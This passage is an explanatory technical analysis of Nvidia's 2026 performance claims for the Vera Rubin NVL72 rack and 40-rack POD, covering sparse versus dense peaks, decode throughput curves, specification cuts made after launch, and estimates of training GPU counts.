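# Nvidia's performance claims for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack and the 40-rack POD

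## What Nvidia announced and how to read its figures

Vera Rubin NVL72 is a cabinet-sized computer for training and running large AI models. It contains 72 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which are replacing the company's Blackwell generation. Nvidia dominates the market for AI accelerators, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites a projection that it will hold 70–75% of sales through the decade. Nvidia says Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI plan to use the rack. Its performance figures therefore bear on what the next models will cost to build and run.

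### The claims and their dates

Nvidia made the claims on 16 March 2026, at its GTC conference in San Jose. They concern training, which sets a model's parameters (its "weights") using data, and inference, the use of the finished model. In its press release, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Opens Agentic AI Frontier* (2026), Nvidia wrote that the rack trains a certain type of large model "with one-fourth the number of GPUs" that Blackwell needs. It also promised "up to 10x higher inference throughput per watt" and "one-tenth the cost per token". Tokens are the pieces of text, each about as long as a short word, that models read and write.

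A technical article of the same day, Nvidia's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin POD* (2026), gives the same two inference figures but a different training claim of "up to 4x better training performance". The two training claims are nearly equivalent, because if a quarter of the GPUs finish the same job in the same time, each does four times the work. But GPUs that train a model together spend part of their time exchanging results, and that part tends to grow with the number of GPUs. A comparison that lets the newer system use fewer GPUs therefore slightly favors it, beyond any difference in chip speed. The article's claim is also broader, because it isn't limited to one type of model, and weaker, because "up to" makes 4x a maximum.

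Most of what Nvidia announced in March was already public, because it had shown the rack a year earlier, on 18 March 2025. Its GTC 2025 keynote slides called the rack Vera Rubin NVL144 and listed it at 3.6 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 arithmetic operations a second) and 3.3 times the performance of the Blackwell Ultra rack. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU* explained at the time that the number in the name had doubled from 72 because Nvidia had decided to count the two large pieces of silicon inside each GPU package separately. The research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out that NVL144 kept the cabinet and the 72 packages of the Blackwell design. By January 2026 Nvidia had gone back to "NVL72", so "NVL144" in older articles refers to the same rack.

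Nvidia announced the fourfold and tenfold figures on 5 January 2026 at the CES trade show in Las Vegas. Its press release, *NVIDIA Kicks Off the Next Generation of AI With Rubin* (2026), claimed "up to 10x" lower cost per token and a fourfold cut in the GPUs needed for training, but gave no figure for the rack's inference per watt. Nvidia added that figure in March, when it announced the POD, a set of 40 racks built around the NVL72, and dropped "up to" from the cost claim. That day it also claimed up to 35 times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt, but this applies to an NVL72 working together with a separate rack of Groq inference chips, while the tenfold figure is for the NVL72 alone.

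All of these were forecasts when Nvidia published them. The rack was due to ship in the second half of 2026.

### Why 72 GPUs share a rack

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, performs many simple calculations at once. Nvidia developed GPUs for video games, but neural networks need much the same arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of fast memory in the same package.

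One GPU's memory is too small for a model with a trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte per parameter, such a model takes up 500 GB before it processes any input, so at least two GPUs have to hold it. They then have to pass intermediate results to each other for every token. Ordinary data-centre networks are slow for this, so Nvidia connects the GPUs with NVLink, a private network of switches and about 5,000 copper cables in the back of the rack. This lets software treat the 72 GPUs as one very large GPU with 20.7 TB of memory.

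The popularity of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models makes such a network more valuable. An MoE model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, one of the models that Patel and Singh tabulate, has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion for each token. This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them must stay loaded. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) count 256 experts in DeepSeek-V3 and conclude that the design helps training but makes inference harder because it needs more memory and communication. A rack that spreads the experts over 72 well-connected GPUs suits these models, which is why Nvidia's training claim is about them.

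### Peak speeds and the two Blackwells

Hardware makers quote speed in operations per second, which depends heavily on the precision of the operations, so readers need to know the number format to interpret a figure in exaflops. Sixteen bits can encode 65,536 different values, while four bits can encode only 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so a chip can process more of them per second. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 product page lists one Rubin GPU at 4 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit numbers and 35 with 4-bit numbers.

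Nvidia's 4-bit format is called NVFP4. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, which is too coarse for a whole model, so NVFP4 divides the numbers into small blocks and gives each block its own 8-bit scale factor, with a further 32-bit factor for the whole table. Nvidia's paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that models trained this way on trillions of tokens were about as accurate as those trained with 8-bit numbers. The 4-bit peak speeds are therefore usable in principle for training as well as inference.

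A peak figure can also be "dense" or "sparse". A dense peak counts only operations that the chip performs, while a sparse peak also counts those it skips because one of the numbers being multiplied is zero. In the usual scheme, two of every four weights are zero, in a regular pattern that the hardware can exploit. Developers have to prepare a model so that it has those zeros and still works well. A model without them runs at the dense rate at best.

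The table lists the peak figures from Nvidia's pages for the GB200 NVL72, the GB300 NVL72 and the Vera Rubin rack. The first two are both called "Blackwell".

| Rack | First shipped | 4-bit peak, dense | 4-bit peak, sparse | GPU memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 720 petaflops | 1,440 petaflops | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s |
| GB300 NVL72 | 2025 | 1,080 petaflops | 1,440 petaflops | 20 TB | 576 TB/s |
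| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 2,520 petaflops | 3,600 petaflops | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s |

The GB300 uses a chip called Blackwell Ultra. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* reports that Nvidia described it as a different chip from the original Blackwell, with 1.5 times the 4-bit compute. It also has 1.5 times the memory. Otherwise it is little improved. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds level with the GB200's, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which the GPUs read their memory, is the same.

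"Four times Blackwell" can thus refer to either the GB200 or the GB300. In dense 4-bit arithmetic, the new rack has 3.5 times the peak of the GB200 and 2.3 times that of the GB300. Nvidia's March press release mentions only "the NVIDIA Blackwell platform", but the product page's footnotes show that all three claims use the GB200, the older and weaker rack. That is a legitimate choice, though a customer deciding what to buy in late 2026 would more likely be comparing Vera Rubin with a GB300.

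Mixing dense and sparse figures further distorts comparisons. In January, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 50 petaflops per Rubin GPU for inference, "5x that of Blackwell GB200". Nvidia's product page now marks the 50 petaflops as a sparse figure. A GB200 chip reaches 10 petaflops dense and 20 sparse, so the fivefold gain compares Rubin's sparse peak with Blackwell's dense one. Comparing the two sparse peaks gives a gain of 2.5x. The 3.3x gain in the 2025 slides has the same flaw, because it divides 3.6 exaflops sparse by 1.1 exaflops dense.

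Nvidia has also lowered some specifications since the announcement. In January, Tom's Hardware reported 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth per Rubin GPU, but by November 2026 the product page listed 19.2 TB/s. The rack's NVLink bandwidth fell from 260 to 216 TB/s, while the tenfold claims did not change.

No column in the table shows even a fourfold increase, so a tenfold gain in inference has to come from somewhere else. Finding where it might come from requires looking at how a model produces text.

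### Prefill, decode and memory

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole input at once. The GPU uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of input tokens, so speed is usually limited by how fast the chip can calculate. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. For every token, the GPU has to read the active weights from memory again, and it does little calculation with each. It also has to read the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the conversation so far, which grows with the text. By Patel and Singh's figures, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes up 140 GB in 16-bit numbers, and the cache for one conversation of 128,000 tokens adds 42.9 GB, so the caches for four such conversations take up more memory than the model.

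Decode therefore tends to run at the speed of the memory. A standard rule, the roofline model, makes this exact:

attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is the chip's peak speed, B its memory bandwidth and I the number of operations the software performs per byte it reads. For a Rubin GPU, P is 35 petaflops and B is 19.2 TB/s, so software must perform about 1,800 operations per byte to reach peak speed. Decode for a single user performs only four, because each 4-bit weight occupies half a byte and takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The GPU therefore runs at about 0.2% of its peak.

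The remedy is to serve many users together. The GPU reads each weight once and uses it to compute every user's next token, so with 100 users it performs 400 operations per byte. On these numbers, a Rubin GPU would need a batch of about 450 users to use its full arithmetic capacity, and more with an MoE model, where each expert works for only some of the users. Batching doesn't reduce the KV cache reads per user, because each user has a separate cache and the GPU must read them all.

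Arithmetic speed has long been growing faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. Rubin continues this trend, with 3.5 times the GB200's dense arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth.

### Why faster answers mean fewer tokens

An operator who batches users' requests gets more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for the next token. Engineers call the speed each user sees *interactivity*, measured in tokens per second per user. *Throughput* is the total tokens per second for all users. Nvidia's tenfold claim is about throughput per megawatt, which is throughput divided by the power allotted to the system.

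An imaginary rack A needs 10 milliseconds to read a model's weights and another 0.1 milliseconds to read each user's KV cache. One decode step gives every user one token, so with N users a step takes 10 + 0.1N milliseconds. With 900 users, a step takes 100 milliseconds, so each user gets 10 tokens a second and the rack produces 9,000. If the operator wants to offer each user 50 tokens a second, a step can last only 20 milliseconds, so the rack can serve 100 users and produces 5,000 tokens a second. A second imaginary rack, B, is exactly twice as fast at everything.

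| Tokens per second for each user | Rack A: users | Rack A: total tokens per second | Rack B: users | Rack B: total tokens per second | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 9,000 | 1,900 | 19,000 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 300 | 15,000 | 3 |
| 80 | 25 | 2,000 | 150 | 12,000 | 6 |
| 91 | 10 | 910 | 120 | 10,900 | 12 |

Rack B is twice as fast as rack A, but a seller could truthfully advertise it as "up to 12x". Reading the weights alone takes A 10 milliseconds, so it can never exceed 100 tokens a second for any user. Close to that limit, A has almost no time left for additional users, while B still has plenty. Beyond the limit, A can't serve any users, so the ratio has no meaning.

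If the new rack is s times as fast, the old one needs w milliseconds to read the weights, and a step lasts t milliseconds on both, then the ratio of throughputs is (st − w) ÷ (t − w). With s = 2.4, the actual gain in bandwidth from the GB200 to Vera Rubin, the ratio reaches ten at about 84 tokens a second. This is a toy calculation that leaves out power, so it does not establish that Nvidia's tenfold figure arose this way. It does show that throughput can rise tenfold without a tenfold improvement in any component.

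In real systems, computing power begins to matter again for decode when batches are large enough. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, found in simulations that decode grew more sensitive to computing power as the batch grew. Network delays and the way software divides a model among GPUs also affect performance. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) includes these factors in a model that searches for the fastest service possible at each cost per token. The result is still a curve on which an operator trades speed against cost per token.

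The ratios in Nvidia's own material vary with the lengths of the input and output. Its GTC 2025 slides compared Blackwell with the previous generation, Hopper, on curves of this kind, with batch sizes from 3,072 down to 1. The headline ratio was 25x for inputs of about 1,000 tokens and outputs of 2,000, and 40x for inputs of 32,000 and outputs of 8,000.

In March 2026 Nvidia was fairly open about where on the curve its new tenfold figure lies. In the GTC 2026 keynote, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, divided the curve into price tiers, from a free service with slow answers to a premium one with fast answers from large models. According to the transcript, he said that Vera Rubin raises throughput in every tier, and by ten times in the most valuable one. For a data centre that splits its power equally among four tiers, he put the gain over Blackwell at five times. That figure is for revenue,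 which gives more weight to expensive tokens. A service that mostly sells slow, cheap tokens should expect less than a tenfold gain.

The cost claim depends on the same curve. A rack costs its owner roughly the same per hour no matter how many people it serves, so on rack A a token delivered at 91 tokens per second costs about ten times as much as one delivered at 10.

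## The 60 exaflops of the 40-rack POD

In March, Nvidia said in its article on the POD that the 40 racks together deliver 60 exaflops and contain 1,152 Rubin GPUs. At 72 per rack, the GPUs fill 16 NVL72 racks. Nvidia lists each GPU at 50 petaflops for inference in its 4-bit format, NVFP4, so the 1,152 GPUs together reach 57.6 exaflops. The remaining 2.4 exaflops must come either from rounding or from chips in the other 24 racks.

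### What the other 24 racks do

Those 24 racks come in four types. A Vera CPU rack contains up to 256 of Nvidia's general-purpose processors. AI agents write programs, query databases and call other software, and most of this runs on CPUs, as do the practice environments for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. According to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026), Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, told journalists that the CPUs have to be fast to keep the GPUs busy. Nvidia says one rack can run more than 22,500 environments at once. The 256 CPUs have 88 cores each, or 22,528 in total, so this amounts to one environment per core.

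BlueField-4 STX racks store KV caches. An agent may pause for minutes while a program runs, and its cache still takes up GPU memory that other users need. If the operator deletes the cache, the GPUs have to process the whole text again when the agent resumes. An STX rack keeps the cache on solid-state drives instead. Nvidia claims this gives up to five times as many tokens per second as traditional storage. That claim compares two ways of storing caches, so multiplying it by the NVL72's tenfold gain over Blackwell would be a mistake.

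Spectrum-6 SPX racks hold the switches that connect all the other racks. Each switch chip carries 102.4 terabits a second, and Nvidia builds the optical parts into the same package to save power. Nvidia's product page lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth for each GPU but 0.45 TB/s of networking bandwidth, so a GPU can exchange data with the GPUs in its own rack almost seven times as fast as with those in other racks. Software therefore has to treat the POD, which Nvidia calls "one AI supercomputer", as 16 fast machines joined by a slower network.

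The fourth type, the Groq 3 LPX rack, is the only one of the four that contains AI accelerators. Its 256 Groq chips help the GPUs with decode, the token-by-token stage of inference.

### Rounding or Groq chips

Nvidia's article doesn't break down the 24 racks by type, but its totals allow an estimate of the number of LPX racks. It lists 10 PB/s (petabytes per second) of scale-up bandwidth for the POD, which is the capacity of the links that join the chips in each rack into one unit. The NVL72 racks had 260 TB/s each at launch, so 16 of them provide 4.2 PB/s. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) lists 640 TB/s for an LPX rack, so nine LPX racks would bring the total to 9.9 PB/s.

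Nine LPX racks would also fill the gap in computing power. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*, gives 1.2 petaflops per Groq chip, or 0.31 exaflops per rack. Nine racks would add 2.8 exaflops, for a total of 60.4. Ten would bring the totals to 10.6 PB/s of bandwidth and 60.7 exaflops, which also fits if Nvidia rounded both figures down. The remaining 14 or 15 racks would be for CPUs, storage and networking.

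Rounding alone could also explain the figure, since 57.6 is 60 to the nearest ten. But Nvidia did not round a similar figure in January, when Boyle's *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems* gave 50.4 exaflops for 14 NVL72 racks, exactly 50 petaflops for each of their 1,008 GPUs. The Groq chips seem the likelier explanation, because the bandwidth total makes little sense without them. If the 60 exaflops do include the Groq chips, the figure adds their 8-bit operations to the GPUs' 4-bit operations. This matters little in practice, because the GPUs would still supply about 95% of the total.

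### The claim of 35 times with Groq racks

The LPX racks matter more for another of Nvidia's claims, that an NVL72 paired with them delivers up to 35 times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt. Their chips, called LPUs (language processing units), use technology that Nvidia licensed from the start-up Groq in December 2025, reportedly for $20 billion. An LPU keeps its data in SRAM, memory built into the processor. SRAM is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon, so each LPU has only 500 MB, compared with a Rubin GPU's 288 GB. According to Buck, an LPU reads its memory at 150 TB/s, almost eight times the Rubin GPU's current speed. An LPX rack reads its memory nearly 30 times as fast as an NVL72 but holds less than a hundredth as much data.

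The two kinds of rack therefore share the work on each token. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which reads the KV cache, and a feed-forward part. In an MoE model, the feed-forward part consists of the experts, which contain most of the weights. The KV caches of long conversations are far too large for SRAM, so the GPUs compute attention and the LPUs compute the feed-forward part. According to Buck, both kinds of chip work "at every layer of the AI model on every token" during decode, so intermediate results have to travel between the racks many times for each token. Tom's Hardware described a simpler division, in which the GPUs do prefill and the LPUs do decode.

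One LPX rack has too little memory for the models Nvidia has in mind. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB in 4-bit numbers, and an LPX rack holds 128 GB. Four racks would just hold it, or eight if the LPUs store the weights as 8-bit numbers, the format for which Mujtaba gives their speed. An operator would therefore have to buy several LPX racks to get the gain on even one such model. Throughput per megawatt accounts for the racks' electricity use but not their price.

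The claim also applies to an unusually fast service. CRN reports that Buck assumed a trillion-parameter model that gives each user 500 tokens a second at a price of $45 per million tokens. The article puts the throughput at 300 tokens a second per megawatt, which must be an error, because a single user would receive more than that. The footnote on Nvidia's product page describes a harder case for the $45 tier, a two-trillion-parameter model with 400,000 tokens already in the KV cache. Nvidia still labels the result "projected".

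Blackwell may be unable to reach 500 tokens a second. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found that a GB200 rack could not reach even 300 tokens a second per user with DeepSeek R1, a smaller model. Nvidia must have either assumed a faster Blackwell set-up than the one they tested or measured the gain against Blackwell running at a lower speed per user. Ratios taken near an old rack's limit are inflated, as with the imaginary racks A and B, so the 35x is a poor guide to what LPX would do for an ordinary chatbot.

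Nvidia seems to see LPX as a specialist product too. Buck said the company was concentrating on developers who offer trillion-parameter models at high speed, and DataCenterNews US reports that Nebius is the first AI cloud provider to adopt LPX. Nvidia had earlier planned to pair the Rubin GPU with a different chip, the Rubin CPX, which it announced in September 2025. The CPX was to take over prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis expected it to use cheaper memory at 2 TB/s, a tenth of the speed then planned for the Rubin GPU. By March 2026 Nvidia had put the CPX on hold to focus on LPX and decode.

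### The sparse 50 petaflops

Nearly all of the POD's 60 exaflops depend on the figure of 50 petaflops per GPU. This is the sparse peak, which Nvidia gives for inference, while for training it gives the dense peak of 35 petaflops. The launch specifications that Mujtaba reproduced have a footnote mark on the training figure but not on the inference figure. Nvidia identifies the inference figure as sparse in a footnote to its June 2026 datasheet.

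Rubin's sparsity drops some of a model's activations, the intermediate values that the model computes afresh for every input. In each group of four, the chip keeps two values, sets the other two to zero, and records which ones it kept. The next multiplication skips the zeros and runs twice as fast. The chip does this while the model is running, so the model needs no retraining. In the usual kind of sparsity, which Nvidia has supported since its Ampere chips of 2020, developers remove some of a model's weights in advance. Ibarra and colleagues say that nobody used it, because it meant pruning and retraining the model.

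In attention, the chip first computes, in full, a score for how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. It then discards half of the scores, and a function called softmax turns the rest into shares that add up to 100%. The chip uses these shares to take a weighted average of the information stored for the earlier tokens, and only this last multiplication runs at double speed.

Scoring and averaging need about the same number of operations, so doubling the speed of one cuts their combined time by at most a quarter. Ibarra and colleagues say the technique also works in the feed-forward layers. Nvidia's own peak figures imply a gain of 43%, from 35 to 50 petaflops, rather than a doubling.

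The accuracy lost depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose a token has only four predecessors and the chip keeps the two largest scores. If the scores are 5, 1, 0 and 0, softmax would have given the first token 97% of the weight and the two dropped tokens about 1% between them. If all four scores are equal, the chip loses half of the information. The fixed two-in-four pattern can also reduce accuracy in long texts. When four neighbouring tokens all matter, as in a name that the model splits into four pieces, the chip has to drop two of them, even though it keeps two from every irrelevant group.

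In its June datasheet, Nvidia calls the technique "adaptive compression" and says that it preserves accuracy. But in July, Ibarra and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had published no accuracy data, and that discarding half of the attention scores "is not obviously free". They also concluded that CoreWeave, a cloud company that had just published tests of the rack, did not appear to have used the feature, and that tuned software for it did not yet exist. CoreWeave's results are therefore not weakened by doubts about the feature's accuracy, but they also provide no evidence that a real model can use 50 petaflops.

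At least one of Nvidia's tenfold claims does assume sparsity. Nvidia says the HGX Rubin NVL8, a smaller server with eight Rubin GPUs, has ten times the throughput of the corresponding Blackwell server. The datasheet's footnote shows that this comparison uses sparse arithmetic for Rubin and dense for Blackwell. Nvidia's footnotes on the NVL72's tenfold claims do not mention sparsity.

### The POD in other number formats

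The dense figure, which is also Nvidia's training figure, is the better choice for anyone who doubts that a model can safely lose half of its activations. The table applies the product page's peaks to the POD's 16 NVL72 racks and leaves out the Groq chips.

| Number format | One Rubin GPU | 1,152 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (NVFP4), sparse | 50 petaflops | 57.6 exaflops |
| 4-bit (NVFP4), dense | 35 petaflops | 40.3 exaflops |
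| 8-bit or 6-bit (FP8/FP6), dense | 17.5 petaflops | 20.2 exaflops |
| 16-bit (BF16/FP16), dense | 4 petaflops | 4.6 exaflops |
| 32-bit (FP32) | 0.13 petaflops | 0.15 exaflops |
| 64-bit (FP64) | 0.033 petaflops | 0.038 exaflops |

Compared with the headline figure, the dense 4-bit peak is a third lower and the 16-bit peak is a thirteenth as high. Going from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers doubles their length but cuts the speed by a factor of more than four, which suggests that Nvidia designed the chip mainly for short formats. A developer who still trains in 16-bit numbers would get very little of the advertised speed.

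The last row is the one to compare with scientific supercomputers. The Top500 list, which ranks those machines, also rates them in exaflops, but it counts 64-bit operations. In 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine to exceed one exaflop on that list. It would take 26 PODs to reach a peak of one exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic, so a POD is not 60 times as fast as Frontier. Top500 ratings also come from measuring how fast a machine solves a large system of equations, whereas Nvidia's figures are theoretical peaks that no real program reaches.

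Scientists use 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, because simulations of weather or aircraft wings repeat calculations many times and small rounding errors build up. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers. There is no fixed conversion between 4-bit and 64-bit exaflops, because the ratio of the two peak speeds varies by chip. On Rubin, the sparse 4-bit peak is about 1,500 times the 64-bit peak.

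Software can narrow the gap for some scientific work by splitting each 64-bit number into short pieces, multiplying the pieces on the chip's fast low-precision circuits and combining the results. The June datasheet lists 0.2 petaflops per GPU with this emulation, six times the native figure. That would give the POD 0.23 exaflops, though only for multiplying matrices.

### Specifications that changed after the launch

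Nvidia has not altered these arithmetic peaks since the launch, but it has altered the speeds at which the rack moves data.

| Specification | June 2026 datasheet | November 2026 product page | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −13% |
| Memory bandwidth per rack | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | −11% |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s | −17% |
| NVLink bandwidth per rack | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s | −17% |
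| Network bandwidth per rack | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | +12.5% |
| GPU memory per rack | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB | none |

The rack's memory bandwidth seems to have fallen by a smaller percentage than the GPU's only because the rack figure is rounded. At 19.2 TB/s each, 72 GPUs provide 1,382 TB/s. The NVLink cut takes about 0.7 PB/s off the POD's advertised 10 PB/s. PCWPlus.hu's *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports a larger cut for the eight-GPU NVL8 server, whose memory bandwidth fell by 26%, from 176 to 130 TB/s, and whose memory fell from 2.3 to 2 TB.

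Nvidia made the changes between June and October 2026. The June datasheet had the old values, marked as preliminary. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) dates the edits to September and says that Nvidia did not announce them. It is the only source for the month, and not a strong one. By 26 October, HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) had compared the new documents with the June ones. Three days later, TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) reported that Nvidia had commented officially on the reductions.

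The most likely cause of the cut in memory bandwidth is that suppliers could not make memory as fast as Nvidia wanted. Nvidia first advertised 13 TB/s for Rubin in March 2025, then raised the figure to 20.5 TB/s that September and 22 TB/s in January 2026. In February, SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia was trying to catch up with AMD's competing MI450 and had asked for speeds well above the industry standard for HBM4, the type of memory Rubin uses. It added that suppliers were having trouble reaching them and that the first shipments would probably be closer to 20 TB/s. A total of 20.5 TB/s requires each connection on the memory chips to carry 10 gigabits a second, while 22 TB/s requires about 10.7 and 19.2 TB/s requires 9.4. The final 19.2 TB/s is a little below SemiAnalysis's forecast but still almost 50% above what Nvidia first advertised.

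Slow memory does not explain the NVLink cut, because NVLink traffic runs through Nvidia's own switches and copper cables.

The old values still appear in some places. Nvidia's March article on the POD gives 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. Nvidia's page for the DGX version of the rack, which it sells under its own brand, listed 1,580 TB/s of memory bandwidth in July, and its NVLink page listed 3.6 TB/s in late August. Both dates are before the reported edits, so Nvidia may have corrected those pages since. The current product page is the safer source for a purchase or a calculation.

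The cuts matter most for decode, which memory bandwidth usually limits. A Rubin GPU now has 2.4 times the bandwidth of a GB200 chip, not the 2.75 times Nvidia announced. Throughput can fall by more than the bandwidth does when an operator promises fast answers. In the earlier example, where an imaginary old rack delivers 84 tokens a second to each user, a new rack with 2.75 times the speed would have about 12 times the throughput, and one with 2.4 times the speed would have ten times. Training depends more on arithmetic, though slower NVLink can limit it when the GPUs exchange a lot of data.

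## The claim of four times the training performance

Nvidia's fourfold training figure is a projection for a run that nobody has carried out. The footnote on Nvidia's product page describes an MoE model with 10 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. Nvidia estimated how many GPUs this would take with GB200 racks and with Vera Rubin racks, and concluded that the newer racks would need a quarter as many. The footnote gives neither GPU count, but both can be roughly calculated.

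### How many GPUs the run would need

The usual estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

When the model processes a token to predict the next one (the forward pass), each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per active parameter for each token. In an MoE model, only the active parameters count because each token is processed by only some of the experts.

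Nvidia's footnote doesn't state how many of the 10 trillion parameters are active. This calculation assumes 500 billion, or 5%. That is close to the proportion in DeepSeek-V3, which has about 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, according to Nvidia. With that assumption, the run takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (10^14) = 3 × 10^26 operations.

A 30-day month has 2.6 million seconds, so the GPUs together have to sustain about 116 exaflops. One Rubin GPU has a dense 4-bit peak of 35 petaflops, but GPUs in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data or doing work that the formula leaves out. At an assumed utilization of 30% of peak, each GPU contributes 10.5 petaflops and the job takes about 11,000 Rubin GPUs, or 153 racks. If Nvidia's claim is right, the same job would take about 44,000 GB200 GPUs.

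Both assumptions have a large effect on the number of Rubin GPUs:

| Active parameters | 10% of peak | 20% of peak | 30% of peak | 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 16,500 | 8,300 | 5,500 | 4,100 |
| 500 billion | 33,100 | 16,500 | 11,000 | 8,300 |
| 1 trillion | 66,100 | 33,100 | 22,000 | 16,500 |

The 30% looks optimistic. Nvidia's record for training DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 racks is 1.65 petaflops per GPU, or 11% of that chip's dense 4-bit peak of 15 petaflops and 33% of its 8-bit peak of 5 petaflops. The 8-bit peak is probably the better comparison, because Nvidia describes using 8-bit arithmetic for attention and the model's final layer in its DeepSeek-V3 runs of June 2026. So 30% is a realistic utilization for 8-bit training, but nobody has shown it for 4-bit training at this scale. If a Rubin GPU trains twice as fast as a GB300 GPU, as it did in the November benchmark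 described below, it would reach 3.3 petaflops, or 9% of its 4-bit peak, and the run would take about 35,000 Rubin GPUs.

The formula is a smaller source of error. In Nvidia's record run, each GPU processed 6,338 tokens a second, which comes to 1.41 petaflops by the formula. Nvidia counted 1.65, or 17% more. Much of the difference probably comes from attention, which compares tokens with each other and so takes operations that don't depend on the number of parameters. Training on very long documents would widen the gap.

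Most of these uncertainties cancel out in the fourfold ratio, because the model and the tokens are the same on both systems. The ratio then depends mainly on the speed that each GPU actually achieves. Rubin's dense 4-bit peak is 3.5 times the GB200's, so to be four times as fast, it has to reach a higher percentage of its peak than the GB200 does, for example 30% against 26%.

### Where a factor of four could come from

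Nvidia's projection must therefore include something besides peak speed. The table shows how much a Rubin GPU improves on each of the two Blackwell GPUs, using the November 2026 specifications.

| Per GPU | Gain over GB200 | Gain over GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic, dense | 3.5x | 2.3x |
| 8-bit arithmetic, dense | 3.5x | 3.5x |
| 16-bit arithmetic, dense | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4x | 2.4x |
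| NVLink bandwidth | 1.7x | 1.7x |
| Memory capacity | 1.5x | 1.0x |

A training step combines arithmetic, memory access and communication. If both systems do the same work in the same number format, the gain for the whole step can't exceed the largest gain among the parts that limit it. The largest gain among arithmetic, memory and NVLink is 3.5x, so a fourfold gain requires the GB200 to do extra work or use a slower format.

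Limited memory is one reason the GB200 might do extra work. During the forward pass, a GPU stores intermediate results that it will need again in the backward pass. If they don't all fit, it discards some and recomputes them later. Repeating the whole forward pass increases the work from six operations per parameter to eight. If the GB200 had to repeat 43% of the forward pass and Rubin none of it, the 3.5x advantage would become 4x.

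A common training recipe keeps 16 bytes per parameter, for the weight, its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and some running averages. For a 10-trillion-parameter model, one copy takes up 160 TB, which fills eight Vera Rubin racks or 12 GB200 racks before the GPUs store any intermediate results. Spreading a model over more GPUs also means more communication between them. Nvidia gives both memory pressure and communication as reasons why the GB300 trains faster than the GB200. The GB300 has almost as much memory as Rubin, so neither effect would give Rubin much of an advantage over it.

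The number format could matter even more. If Nvidia assumed 4-bit training on Rubin and 8-bit training on the GB200, Rubin's peak would be seven times the GB200's, and 4x would be a cautious claim. The footnote doesn't specify the format. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* (2026) reports that the company used NVFP4, a 4-bit format, to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. But Blackwell GPUs can use NVFP4 too, so a comparison that used it only on Rubin would measure a change in method as well as hardware.

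NVLink, however, could reduce the gain to below 3.5x. In every MoE layer, the GPUs send each token to its experts and collect the results, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. Nvidia's June software overlapped nearly all of this traffic with calculation, so it added almost no time. But Rubin speeds up calculation much more than it speeds up NVLink, so traffic that fit within the calculation time on Blackwell may not fit on Rubin.

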